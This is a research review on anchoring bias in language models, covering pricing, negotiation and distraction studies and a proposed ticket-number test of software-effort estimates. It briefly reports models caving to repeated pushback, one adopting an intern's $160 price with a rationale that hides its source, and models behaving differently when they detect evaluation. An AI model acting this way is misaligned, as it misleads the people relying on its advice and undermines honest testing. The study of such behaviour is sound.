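Cohen and Hage-Youssef (2026), in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini to set the launch price of a T-shirt. The brief included the unit cost of $12, the target profit margin and the prices of rival shirts, which were $40 to $95 in the intended category. Without a suggested price, the median answer was $65 for Claude and $58 for GPT. Other runs added a sentence that attributed a suggested price to an intern, a colleague, a manager, a consulting firm, the consultancy McKinsey, a previous analysis or another language model.

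On average across these sources, a suggestion of $52 lowered Claude's price by $5.38, and a suggestion of $78 raised it by $6.41. The prices therefore differed by $11.79 and the suggestions by $26, which gives an anchoring index of 0.45 (11.79 / 26). The same calculation for other pairs of suggestions gives the following values.

| Pair of suggested prices | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
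| About 20% below and above the model's usual price | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| About 55% below and above the model's usual price | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| $10 and $160 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

Both models gave less weight to suggestions that fitted the brief badly. In the experiment about San Francisco's temperature, by contrast, an absurd anchor influenced people as much as a plausible one. Claude also gave more weight to better sources. For the closest pair of prices, its index was 0.30 when the suggestion came from an intern and 0.63 when it came from McKinsey.

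A sensible adviser might do much the same, since even an intern's suggestion carries some information about what the company has in mind. The experiment can't show whether either model would ignore an uninformative number, because none of its numbers came from a source like the random-number generator in Jhang's test.

When an intern suggested $58, which was already GPT's usual price, GPT's average price rose from about $57 to $63, moving further from the suggestion. This looks like neither anchoring nor a sensible use of information. The same suggestion from each of the other six sources also raised the average, but by less. Adding a suggestion must have pushed the price up whatever number it contained. Comparing high and low suggestions cancels out much of this effect, but comparing a suggestion with no suggestion does not.

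Cohen and Hage-Youssef also made the brief less informative, either by replacing exact figures with wide ranges or by leaving out the target margin and the cost of finding customers. The effects hardly changed, though we might expect a model given less information to rely more on a suggestion. The version with omissions still included the rival prices, which may have been enough to keep the models' confidence in their answers fairly high.

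Suggestions influenced Claude much more after it had already given a price. The researchers asked, "Are you sure that this is the right selling price?" and then repeated the suggestion and its source. After one such challenge, Claude switched to exactly the suggested price in at least 97% of conversations when the suggestion was within 20% of its usual price. It switched to $160 in 13% of conversations after one challenge and in 83% after up to five. GPT switched less often. It moved to $70 in 32% of conversations after one challenge and in 68% after up to five, and it never moved to $160.

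Claude resisted a suggestion of $10 much more, accepting it in only 13% of conversations even after repeated challenges. This makes some sense, since the company would lose money on every shirt at that price. Neither model accepted $1,000.

In one conversation, Claude first recommended $48 as a competitive price for an ordinary premium T-shirt. After being told that an intern had suggested $160, it recommended $160 and explained that the shirt belonged in the luxury range. A manager who read only the second answer would have no reason to suspect that the price came from the intern.

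This looks more like giving in to pressure than like anchoring. People's estimates usually move part of the way towards an anchor. When the suggested price was far from Claude's own but not absurd, Claude mostly either matched it exactly or stayed within $2 of its original price. Each challenge also expressed doubt as well as suggesting a price, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the number mattered by itself.

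An earlier study of pricing found smaller effects. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* (2025) asked five models for the launch price of a smartwatch, with 20 runs for a low anchor and 20 for a high one. The anchoring index was 0.13 for GPT-4o and 0.06 for GPT-4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 Beta and Sonar showed no variation. They may have ignored the anchors, or they may have favoured a customary price so strongly that a modest influence couldn't change it. The paper interprets its results as sensitivity to irrelevant numbers, but a model can easily take a number that accompanies a pricing question as a hint.

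### Offers and estimates from other models

In a negotiation, the anchor comes from someone with an interest in the outcome. In their haggling experiment, Takenami and colleagues instructed some sellers to open above their target price, and also compared models that played both sides. The instruction lowered the buyer's score by 0.54 points for GPT-4 and 0.63 for Llama 3. Telling the Llama buyer about the tactic recovered only 0.19 points of that loss.

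Besides raising the opening offer, an informative anchor, the instruction may have made the seller bargain harder. In one negotiation over an apartment, a GPT-4o seller opened at $2,550 and settled for $2,150 without the instruction, and opened at $2,750 and settled for $2,450 with it. The opening price rose by $200 but the final price rose by $300, which is more than we would expect if the buyer had only moved part of the way towards the higher number. Takenami and colleagues let the sellers choose their own opening prices to make the negotiations more flexible, so the experiment shows the effect of a bargaining tactic, not of a number alone.

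The buyers' own ratings were a poor indicator of the worse deals. The researchers looked closely at 50 pairs of negotiations between GPT-4o models, and in 32 of them the buyer reported greater satisfaction when the seller used the tactic. They suggest that the buyer treated the seller's concession from a high price as a success.

Models that work together also see each other's estimates, which are usually useful. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), models estimated the number of plastic disks in a jar from photographs, and their estimates became much more accurate after discussion. A model that treated every number from another model as an irrelevant anchor would lose this benefit.

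A group can still rely too heavily on its members' opinions. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) measured how open models were to influence from their peers, on a scale where 1 means a model gives its initial opinion no special weight. Averages ranged from 0.82 for GPT-4o mini to 0.98 for Mistral Large. Results from one task may not apply to another. In *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026), which used thermometer readings from a display, people were vulnerable to anchors that were too low, but GPT models did not show the same weakness.

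The word "anchor" has a different meaning in Pokharel and Dantu (2026), *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*. Their experiment had three copies of a model diagnose a disease from its symptoms. Over five further rounds, each copy saw its own last answer and one neighbour's, then revised its probabilities. Pokharel and Dantu describe each revision as follows:

change in probability = α × (neighbour's probability − own probability) + β × (hidden anchor − own probability)

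Here α is the strength of the neighbour's influence, and β is the strength of the hidden anchor's pull. The hidden anchor is a belief that the researchers infer from the model's answers. Suppose a copy gives a diagnosis a probability of 0.5, its neighbour gives 0.6, and the hidden anchor is 0.9. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.3, the probability rises by 0.02 because of the neighbour and by 0.12 because of the hidden anchor, reaching 0.64, which is higher than either copy started with. This would explain why a group sometimes became more confident in the right diagnosis than any member had been at the start, which could not happen if the copies only averaged their opinions.

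The hidden anchor considerably improved predictions of new runs for Llama-3.1-70B, did not improve them on average for Qwen3-32B, and made them worse for gpt-oss-20b. Since nobody showed the models this number, the study isn't evidence that numbers in a prompt sway them. If anything, a strong hidden anchor would make numbers from others sway a model less.

### Numbers with no bearing on the task

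The table below sorts the main results by how much the number deserved to count. Only the last row has a plainly irrelevant anchor.

| Number in the prompt | How much it deserved to count | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Exact number of errors (Yang) | Close to an instruction | Index of 0.82 to 0.94 for GPT and Claude, about 0.05 or less for Gemini |
| Other models' estimates (*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*) | Informative | More accurate estimates after discussion |
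| Seller's opening offer (Takenami and colleagues) | Informative | Buyer's score lower by about 0.4 to 0.6 points |
| Suggested T-shirt price (Cohen and Hage-Youssef) | Weakly informative | Index of 0.04 to 0.69, depending on the model and the price |
| Earlier score (Kapetanovic and colleagues) | Random, but weakly informative as presented | New score lower by 0.01 to 0.71 points out of 5 |
| Smartwatch anchor (*Anchoring Bias in Generative AI*) | Weakly informative at most | Index of 0.13 and 0.06 for two models, no change for three |
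| Sum of two dice before a sentencing decision (Imperatrice and colleagues) | Irrelevant | Index of about 0.05 |

The average sentence rose by only 0.47 months across the full range of the dice, from 2 to 12, a small effect like those incidental anchors have on people. But Jev's ratings of one shoplifting case are a poor guide to what a general assistant would do with a long document.

No published study seems to have tested whether ticket numbers, page counts, dates or unrelated invoices in work documents sway language models. Some of Vaccaro's 2,430 versions of the anchoring test included an incidental number, but the paper gives one range for all versions together. We still don't know whether a ticket number in an email thread would change a model's estimate of a repair bill.

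The closest evidence comes from mathematical problems with irrelevant details. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) credits Shi and colleagues with an early benchmark, GSM-IC, which added irrelevant information to school problems and substantially reduced models' accuracy. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found that newer reasoning models did well on GSM-IC, so they built a test with trivial questions but stronger distractions. A prompt might say that you have an apple and an orange, add up to five sentences full of numbers, and then ask how many fruits you have, which is always two.

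Models were almost always right when they reasoned little or not at all. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. With five distracting sentences, DeepSeek-R1 was right about 70% of the time in its shortest answers and 30% in its longest, while OpenAI's o3 was steadier. DeepSeek-R1's longer reasoning could be a symptom of its mistakes, since a confused model may write more. The result for Claude is stronger evidence that extra reasoning can do harm, because its accuracy also fell when the researchers explicitly asked for more. Gema and colleagues observed that models tried to use all the information in the prompt, which often helps but led to mistakes here.

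*Lost in the Noise* (2026) used the same kind of problem to study a small Qwen3 model. It measured the model's attention, which is how strongly the model draws on each part of the text, and found more attention to the distracting sentences when the model answered wrongly. This fits the idea that the numbers misled the model, though the correlation alone can't prove it.

Distractions can also be harder to recognise. *DAGGER* (2026) takes problems in Bangla and adds numbers that concern the same kind of object as the question but belong to another person or situation, so they can't be ruled out as off-topic. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues) found that irrelevant details affected both which steps models chose and how accurately they did the arithmetic. Training on problems with strong distractions improved the results.

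These are failures to ignore irrelevant information, but they are not necessarily anchoring. Suppose a problem says Ana buys three boxes of 12 eggs and her sister is 9 years old. A model that adds the sister's age answers 45 instead of 36. If the sister were 19, it would answer 55. The anchoring index would be 1, yet both answers are further from the sister's age than the correct answer is. The model has mistakenly included the age in its calculation, whereas anchoring would move its estimate toward the age.

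An experiment in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the classic procedure. It added short, irrelevant pieces of text to math problems, which led reasoning models to wrong answers. A question asking whether the answer could be around 175 caused the most errors, more than unrelated trivia did. Like a comparative question, it presents the number as a possible answer. The higher error rate doesn't establish anchoring, however, because the wrong answers would also have to be closer to 175 than the mistakes the models make without the question.

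## Which controls carry over, and a design for realistic work

Each control in the human experiments addressed a particular doubt about people. Some of those doubts don't apply to language models, and others apply in a different form, so a test of whether a ticket number changes a model's estimate of working hours can't simply copy the wheel experiment.

| Control in human experiments | The doubt it answers | With a language model |
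|---|---|---|
| Random assignment to a high or low anchor | The groups may know different things | Works better, because one model can meet every condition |
| Two questionnaires with the anchors swapped | The high anchors may fall on unusual questions | Unnecessary if every question appears with every anchor |
| A wheel, die or bag of slips | The number may look meaningful | Becomes a sentence in the prompt, or a number drawn by a tool |
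| Calibration group | We don't know what people would answer without an anchor | Gives a baseline, but may vary too little to set the anchors |
| Estimates converted to standard deviations | Miles and dollars can't be averaged | Misleading when answers hardly vary |
| Comparative question | People may not notice the number | Easy to copy, but rare in real work |
| Cover story | People may guess the purpose | Weak, because descriptions of the experiments are in the training text |
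| Many participants | One person may be unusual | Repeated runs of one model don't replace them |
| Warning about the anchor | People might ignore it if they tried | Easy to copy, but draws attention to the number |
| Payment for accuracy | People may be careless | No close counterpart |
| Time pressure | More thought might remove the effect | No close counterpart |

### Random assignment and visible randomness

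Mussweiler and colleagues describe a study in which the anchoring effect was still apparent a week after people had considered the number, so a researcher can't test the same person with a high anchor on Monday and a low one on Tuesday. The researcher can test a model with both anchors by using a new conversation for each, provided that features that store information between conversations are turned off.

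The order of the prompts still needs to be random. A provider can change a commercial model without notice, and if all the low anchors came before the change and all the high ones after it, the change would look like anchoring. Shuffling mostly prevents this, but delays in collecting answers can still make the results harder to interpret. Jhang collected 653 of his 3,702 main answers from one version of Gemini 3.8 Flash after his original cutoff date. The late batch also came from a different part of the schedule, so he treats differences between the batches as exploratory.

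Visible randomness is harder to reproduce because a model cannot check a prompt's claim that a number is random, and many statements in prompts are false or out of date.

If the model can use tools, researchers can get closer to the roll of a die. They prompt the model to run a random-number generator, the result appears in the conversation, and the model then makes its estimate. The generator should be truly random. Tversky and Kahneman rigged their wheel to get two fixed anchors, but a researcher who can run a model thousands of times can measure how the estimates change across whatever numbers come up, as Bahník did in Prague. A rigged tool is also risky, since a model with access to its code could find the fixed value. The range should be the same for every question, because a generator that gave numbers up to 100 for small jobs and up to 1,000 for large ones would provide information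 about the size of the job.

The lawyers who threw loaded dice were asked whether the resulting demand was relevant. Researchers could ask a model the same question after its estimate, but its reply may have little to do with how it arrived at that estimate. Jhang's comparison of random and reliable sources is better evidence, because it shows whether the description of the source changes the answer.

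### Calibration groups that hardly vary

Suppose a model estimates 40 hours in all 20 runs without an anchor. The 15th and 85th percentiles are then both 40, so Jacowitz and Kahneman's method would set the low and high anchors to the same number. This can easily happen. In the smartwatch test in *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI*, three of the five models gave the same price on every run.

Bose ran into a similar problem when he adapted an experiment on false consensus, people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their preferences. He asked a model for its own preference and for the percentage of others who would agree, and used repeated runs of the same model as the "others". The runs agreed with each other far more than people do, but the model's guesses were closer to what one would expect of a human group. The model therefore appeared to underestimate agreement by 3.8 to 18.5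 percentage points, the opposite of the human bias. Bose attributes this to the method and points out that the same problem affects any measure that depends on how the tested group's answers are distributed.

Cohen's d divides the shift in the average estimate by the standard deviation. If an anchor moves a model's average from 50 to 51 hours and the standard deviation is half an hour, d is 2. If an anchor moves people's average from 50 to 66 hours and the standard deviation is 20 hours, d is only 0.8. By this measure the model is far more susceptible, though its average rose by 2% and the people's by 32%.

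Anchors can also be set at a fixed ratio to the true value, as Jhang did. This guarantees a gap between the anchor and the true value, but the same ratio may be modest for one question and absurd for another. Researchers could instead take percentiles from human specialists, or ask the model in a separate conversation for the lowest and highest plausible values. The last option seems closest to the purpose of the calibration group, though the model's stated range may not reflect its uncertainty well.

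### Comparative questions and recognisable tests

People at work don't ask comparative questions such as whether a repair will cost more or less than its ticket number, so a test that includes one will probably exaggerate how much such numbers matter in practice. But without the question, the test can't show that a model would resist a number it had to consider. A realistic design therefore needs versions with and without it.

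The question can also change answers by itself, as it did for the Virginia students whose slips were blank. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases. Its anchoring test compares a prompt with no anchor to one that adds a comparative question, so a difference in answers could come from the number or from the added question. Asking the question in both prompts, with a high number in one and a low number in the other, avoids this problem.

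Psychologists use cover stories to keep participants from guessing the purpose of an experiment. In the classroom version, the instructions describe the questionnaire as a pretest to find the best wording for general-knowledge questions. But Mussweiler and colleagues published the cover story and the questions in a textbook chapter, so a model may have learned that the story belongs to the experiment.

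A model that recognises the experiment could distort the results in either direction, by imitating the participants it has read about or by working more carefully than it would on an ordinary task. Bose cites research in which reasoning models detected that they were being evaluated, then refused more often when the prompt looked like an audit and complied more often when it looked hypothetical.

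An ordinary work request is harder to recognise as an anchoring experiment than a trivia question about the United Nations. Researchers can check whether the model recognises it by giving the prompt to separate runs and asking what it is for. If most runs identify an anchoring experiment, the main results may not apply to everyday use. This check may overestimate the problem, because a model that can name the purpose when asked may not have considered it while estimating.

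### Why extra runs and rewards don't replace people

Repeated runs of one model aren't separate people, and Bose's results are discouraging for researchers who hope to create variety by assigning each run a different personality. In his test of reciprocity, another character either did or didn't do the model a favour before making a burdensome request. The model always agreed when given a warm personality and almost never did when given a sceptical one, regardless of the favour. The experiment had therefore measured only the effect of the personality in the prompt.

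Testing several models is better than testing one, but a handful is a very small sample, and models from the same company may share training data and methods. It makes more sense to draw conclusions about one named model and generalise across the tasks people give it.

Paying participants for accuracy has no close counterpart in tests of language models. A prompt can promise a reward, but the model has nothing to spend it on, so the promise only changes the prompt's wording. Limits on reasoning tokens are also a poor substitute for time pressure, since most of the models Kraishan tested hardly changed the length of their reasoning when he raised the limit.

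Payment was mainly a check on carelessness. Another check is to change something that should affect the answer. If a request for one sales report becomes a request for three, the estimated hours should rise. Simonsohn and colleagues proposed a similar comparison for the annoying noise, whose length should have affected its price. If a model estimates 40 hours for both one report and three, it isn't responding to the task, so an estimate that also stays the same when the ticket number changes wouldn't show that the model resists anchoring.

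### A test with ticket numbers

Software estimates are a good place to try this, because psychologists and engineers have already studied how irrelevant information affects them. For *The Impact of Irrelevant Information on Estimates of Software Development Effort*, Grimstad and Jørgensen ran three experiments in which software professionals received the same requirements, with or without irrelevant information. They chose this design because real specifications often contain such information.

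Jørgensen and Grimstad then used the method outside the laboratory in *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates*. They paid 46 outsourcing companies from Eastern Europe and East Asia to estimate the same five projects, and randomly assigned each company a version of the specifications. The companies were doing their normal work for a paying client, a kind of realism that most anchoring tests on models lack.

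Some information in specifications is only partly irrelevant. Jørgensen and Grimstad, in *Human Biases in Forecasting of Work-Effort*, give the example of a client's unrealistically low cost expectation, which lowers forecasts. An engineer could defend a lower forecast by arguing that a client with a small budget probably wants something simple, but would find it much harder to defend a forecast that depends on a ticket number.

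Researchers already use language models for a version of this job. *Story Point Estimation Using Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates them on estimating story points, which software teams use to express relative effort. It suggests that a few examples can help a model learn a project's scale. A realistic prompt may therefore contain past estimates that should influence the answer, along with irrelevant dates and ticket numbers.

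In the proposed test, the model estimates how many hours a programming task will take, since clients pay for hours. The test uses 100 short tickets, each describing a change to a program. One might read: "Let the accounts team export monthly invoices as a spreadsheet, choose the columns, and see a log of failed exports." The tickets should be newly written, because a model may have seen a public ticket along with the time it took. They should also describe familiar kinds of work, so that the model has a rough idea of the answer but can't know it. Known-truth screening is then unnecessary, though the researcher still needs to measure how much the answers vary without an anchor.

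Each ticket appears in these versions, always in a fresh conversation:

| Version | What the prompt adds | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| No number | Nothing | Baseline |
| Label | "Ticket: HERON" | Shows whether any header changes the estimate |
| Incidental number | "Ticket: 100", or 300, 500, 700 or 900 | Tests a number as it appears at work |
| Random number with a question | The output of a random-number generator, and a question about whether the task will take more or fewer hours than that | Tests a number the model has to consider |
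| Informative figure | A record that a colleague spent half or twice the baseline on a nearly identical task | Checks that the test can detect an influence |

The random numbers include 100 and 900, to match the tickets, and half and twice the baseline, to match the colleague's record. If the baseline is 50 hours, the second pair is 25 and 100. Without the second pair, a weak effect could mean only that 900 hours was too absurd for the task. Including it also repeats Jhang's comparison of sources.

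Ticket numbers can carry some information about a job's size. Trackers usually issue them in order, so ticket 100 may date from a project's early days, when jobs tend to be larger. The researcher can reduce this problem by giving the same project age in every prompt. Using five ticket numbers also helps, because estimates should rise with the number if the model is anchoring, but fall if it associates low numbers with large early jobs. With five numbers, a quirk of one, such as the roundness of 100, is also less likely to decide the result.

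We should expect a small effect at most. Ticket numbers and hours are different dimensions, and in people the effect shrinks when the anchor and the answer are on different dimensions. Mussweiler and colleagues give the example of the Brandenburg Gate, where comparing a number with the gate's height influences later estimates of its width less than later estimates of its height.

If estimates rise steadily from ticket 100 to ticket 900, the number is influencing them. If they are equally high for every number and for HERON, the model is responding to the presence of a header. If estimates shift only with the generator and its question, that would suggest that the model must consider a number before it affects the estimate, as people apparently must. If even the colleague's record changes nothing, the test is too insensitive to support any conclusion about ticket numbers.

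Jhang used this kind of check in an experiment on defaults. Some prompts described one option as the default and explained that someone had chosen it at random. In others, an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances recommended that option. He decided beforehand that the advice should move answers by at least 5 percentage points, and it did for every model. Models ignoring the whole prompt therefore can't explain why several of the random labels had small effects.

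### An 8% change with an index near zero

Suppose the average estimate is 48 hours with ticket 100 and 52 hours with ticket 900. The ordinary anchoring index is:

(52 − 48) ÷ (900 − 100) = 0.005

This is about a hundredth of the typical human value, and it looks like proof that the number doesn't matter. The logarithmic index, which compares ratios, is larger but still small:

ln(52 ÷ 48) ÷ ln(900 ÷ 100) = 0.080 ÷ 2.197 = 0.036

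Yet the estimate has risen by about 8%. At $100 an hour, one client gets a quote of $4,800 and another gets $5,200 for the same work. The errors wouldn't cancel out over time, because trackers issue numbers in order and quotes would gradually rise as the project went on.

The ordinary index is small because the anchors are 800 apart and the job takes about 50 hours. Even if ticket 900 doubled the estimate from 48 to 96 hours, the index would be only 0.06.

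The logarithmic index has a different weakness. Its value depends on how the company numbers its tickets. If the company added 10,000 to every number, the tickets would be 10,100 and 10,900. With the same estimates of 48 and 52 hours, the ordinary index would still be 0.005, but the logarithmic index would rise to about 1.05. The logarithmic index works well for quantities such as lengths and prices, where ratios are meaningful, but the ratio of two ticket numbers has no meaning.

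A threshold borrowed from another study can mislead for the same reason. Jhang's smallest index of interest, 0.10, corresponded to a rise of about 8% in the estimate with his anchors, but it corresponds to a rise of about 25% with tickets 100 and 900. A researcher who reused his threshold would dismiss the $400 difference as too small to matter.

The main result should therefore be the change, reported in hours and as a percentage of the quote. The indices are still worth reporting for the generator's numbers, because the prompt does compare those with hours.

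### Tasks and wordings, not runs

The researcher wants to know how ticket numbers affect software estimates in general, so the unit of analysis is the task. For each task, the researcher averages the answers under each ticket number and takes the difference between the two averages. One hundred tasks give 100 differences, however many times the researcher runs each task.

The wording of the prompts matters at least as much. In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Pagliaro (2026) measured eleven biases and separated the uncertainty due to the limited number of trials from the uncertainty due to how he phrased the prompts. According to Bose, the phrasing was the larger source for most of the biases. Many effects were statistically significant when Pagliaro analysed individual trials but not when he applied a stricter test to the different phrasings.

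For example, suppose six wordings of the estimation prompt produce shifts of 12%, 9%, 1%, 0%, −2% and −5%, an average of 2.5%. With thousands of runs for each wording, each figure is precise, and an analysis that ignores the wordings will show a clear effect. But the six figures vary so much that their average has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points, so a different six wordings could easily have averaged zero.

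If the effects of tasks and wordings simply add up, the uncertainty of the average shift has three sources:

variance = a² ÷ tasks + b² ÷ wordings + c² ÷ (tasks × wordings × runs)

Here a is how much the true shift differs from task to task, b is how much it differs from wording to wording, and c is the chance variation in the difference between one answer given after a high number and one given after a low number. The standard error is the square root of the variance. Suppose a is 10 percentage points, b is 4 and c is 30.

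| Tasks | Wordings | Runs of each prompt | Answers per ticket number | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 10 | 400 | 4.6 |
| 40 | 1 | 80 | 3,200 | 4.3 |
| 40 | 8 | 10 | 3,200 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 8 | 4 | 3,200 | 1.8 |

Increasing the number of runs eightfold barely reduces the first design's standard error, while spreading the same number of answers over eight wordings halves it. Treating the 3,200 answers in the second design as independent would give a standard error of 0.5 points, about eight times too small.

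We won't know the real values of a, b and c until someone runs a pilot, but Jhang's method doesn't require them in advance. He drew 5,000 new samples from his data by picking whole items at random with replacement, keeping all the answers to each item together, and used the spread of the results as the margin of error. For the ticket test, the researcher should resample the wordings as well as the tasks. The wordings should be modeled on real requests, such as a form, a short chat message or a forwarded email, because eight light edits of one sentence would make the result look more general than it is.

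The last design in the table is practical to run. It has 13 prompts for each task and wording, so it needs 41,600 short answers, about as many trials as Bose released.

The researcher also has to decide beforehand how to handle unusable answers. A model may reply "40 to 60 hours" or ask for more details, and if one ticket number makes it do so more often, leaving those answers out will distort the comparison. Refusals turned out to be the main finding of Bose's experiment, but the software at first counted them as formatting errors because it looked for straight apostrophes and the model typed curly ones.

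A single missing answer can change whether a result is statistically significant. In one of Jhang's tests of hindsight bias, a shift of 1.64 percentage points was significant across 89 items. When he included the 90th item and filled in its missing answer with the least favourable possible value, the shift fell to 1.14 points and was no longer significant. Estimates in hours have no upper limit, so they have no least favourable value to fill in. The best a researcher can do is ask for a single number, allow one retry, and report how many answers are missing in each version.

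### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

To show that an effect is practically absent, the researcher first has to state the smallest effect that would matter.

That figure should depend on the kind of work. If a software firm makes a 10% profit on a typical job, a 5% error in its quotes equals half its profit, so 5% is a reasonable threshold for that firm. A hospital or a court might need a lower one. The researcher should set the threshold before seeing the data, as Jhang did with his, because someone who has already measured a 4% shift can easily argue that only shifts of at least 5% matter.

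An equivalence test then checks whether the data rule out a rise of 5% or more and, separately, a fall of 5% or more, rather than whether the shift differs from zero. If both checks succeed at the conventional 5% level, the effect is practically absent. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the shift lies entirely between −5% and +5%.

With a standard error of 1.8 points, the 90% margin is about 3 points on either side, or a little more because eight wordings are a small sample. A measured shift of 1% would give a range of −2% to 4%, which is inside the limits, so the firm could stop worrying about its average quote. A shift of 4% would give a range of 1% to 7%. The effect would then be real, but the firm couldn't tell whether it was large enough to matter without more tasks and wordings. With the first design in the table, the margin is about 7.5 points on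 either side, so even a measured shift of zero couldn't show that any effect was too small to matter.

An average can also hide opposite errors. If a high ticket number raised the estimate by 8% on half of the tasks and lowered it by 8% on the other half, the average would be zero and the model would pass, even though the ticket number changed every client's price. Measuring each task's shift once isn't enough to detect this, much as one anchoring question tells us little about the person who answers it. The researcher can instead measure each shift twice, with four of the wordings and then with the other four. If the same tasks rise and the same tasks fall both times, the differences between tasks are probably real.
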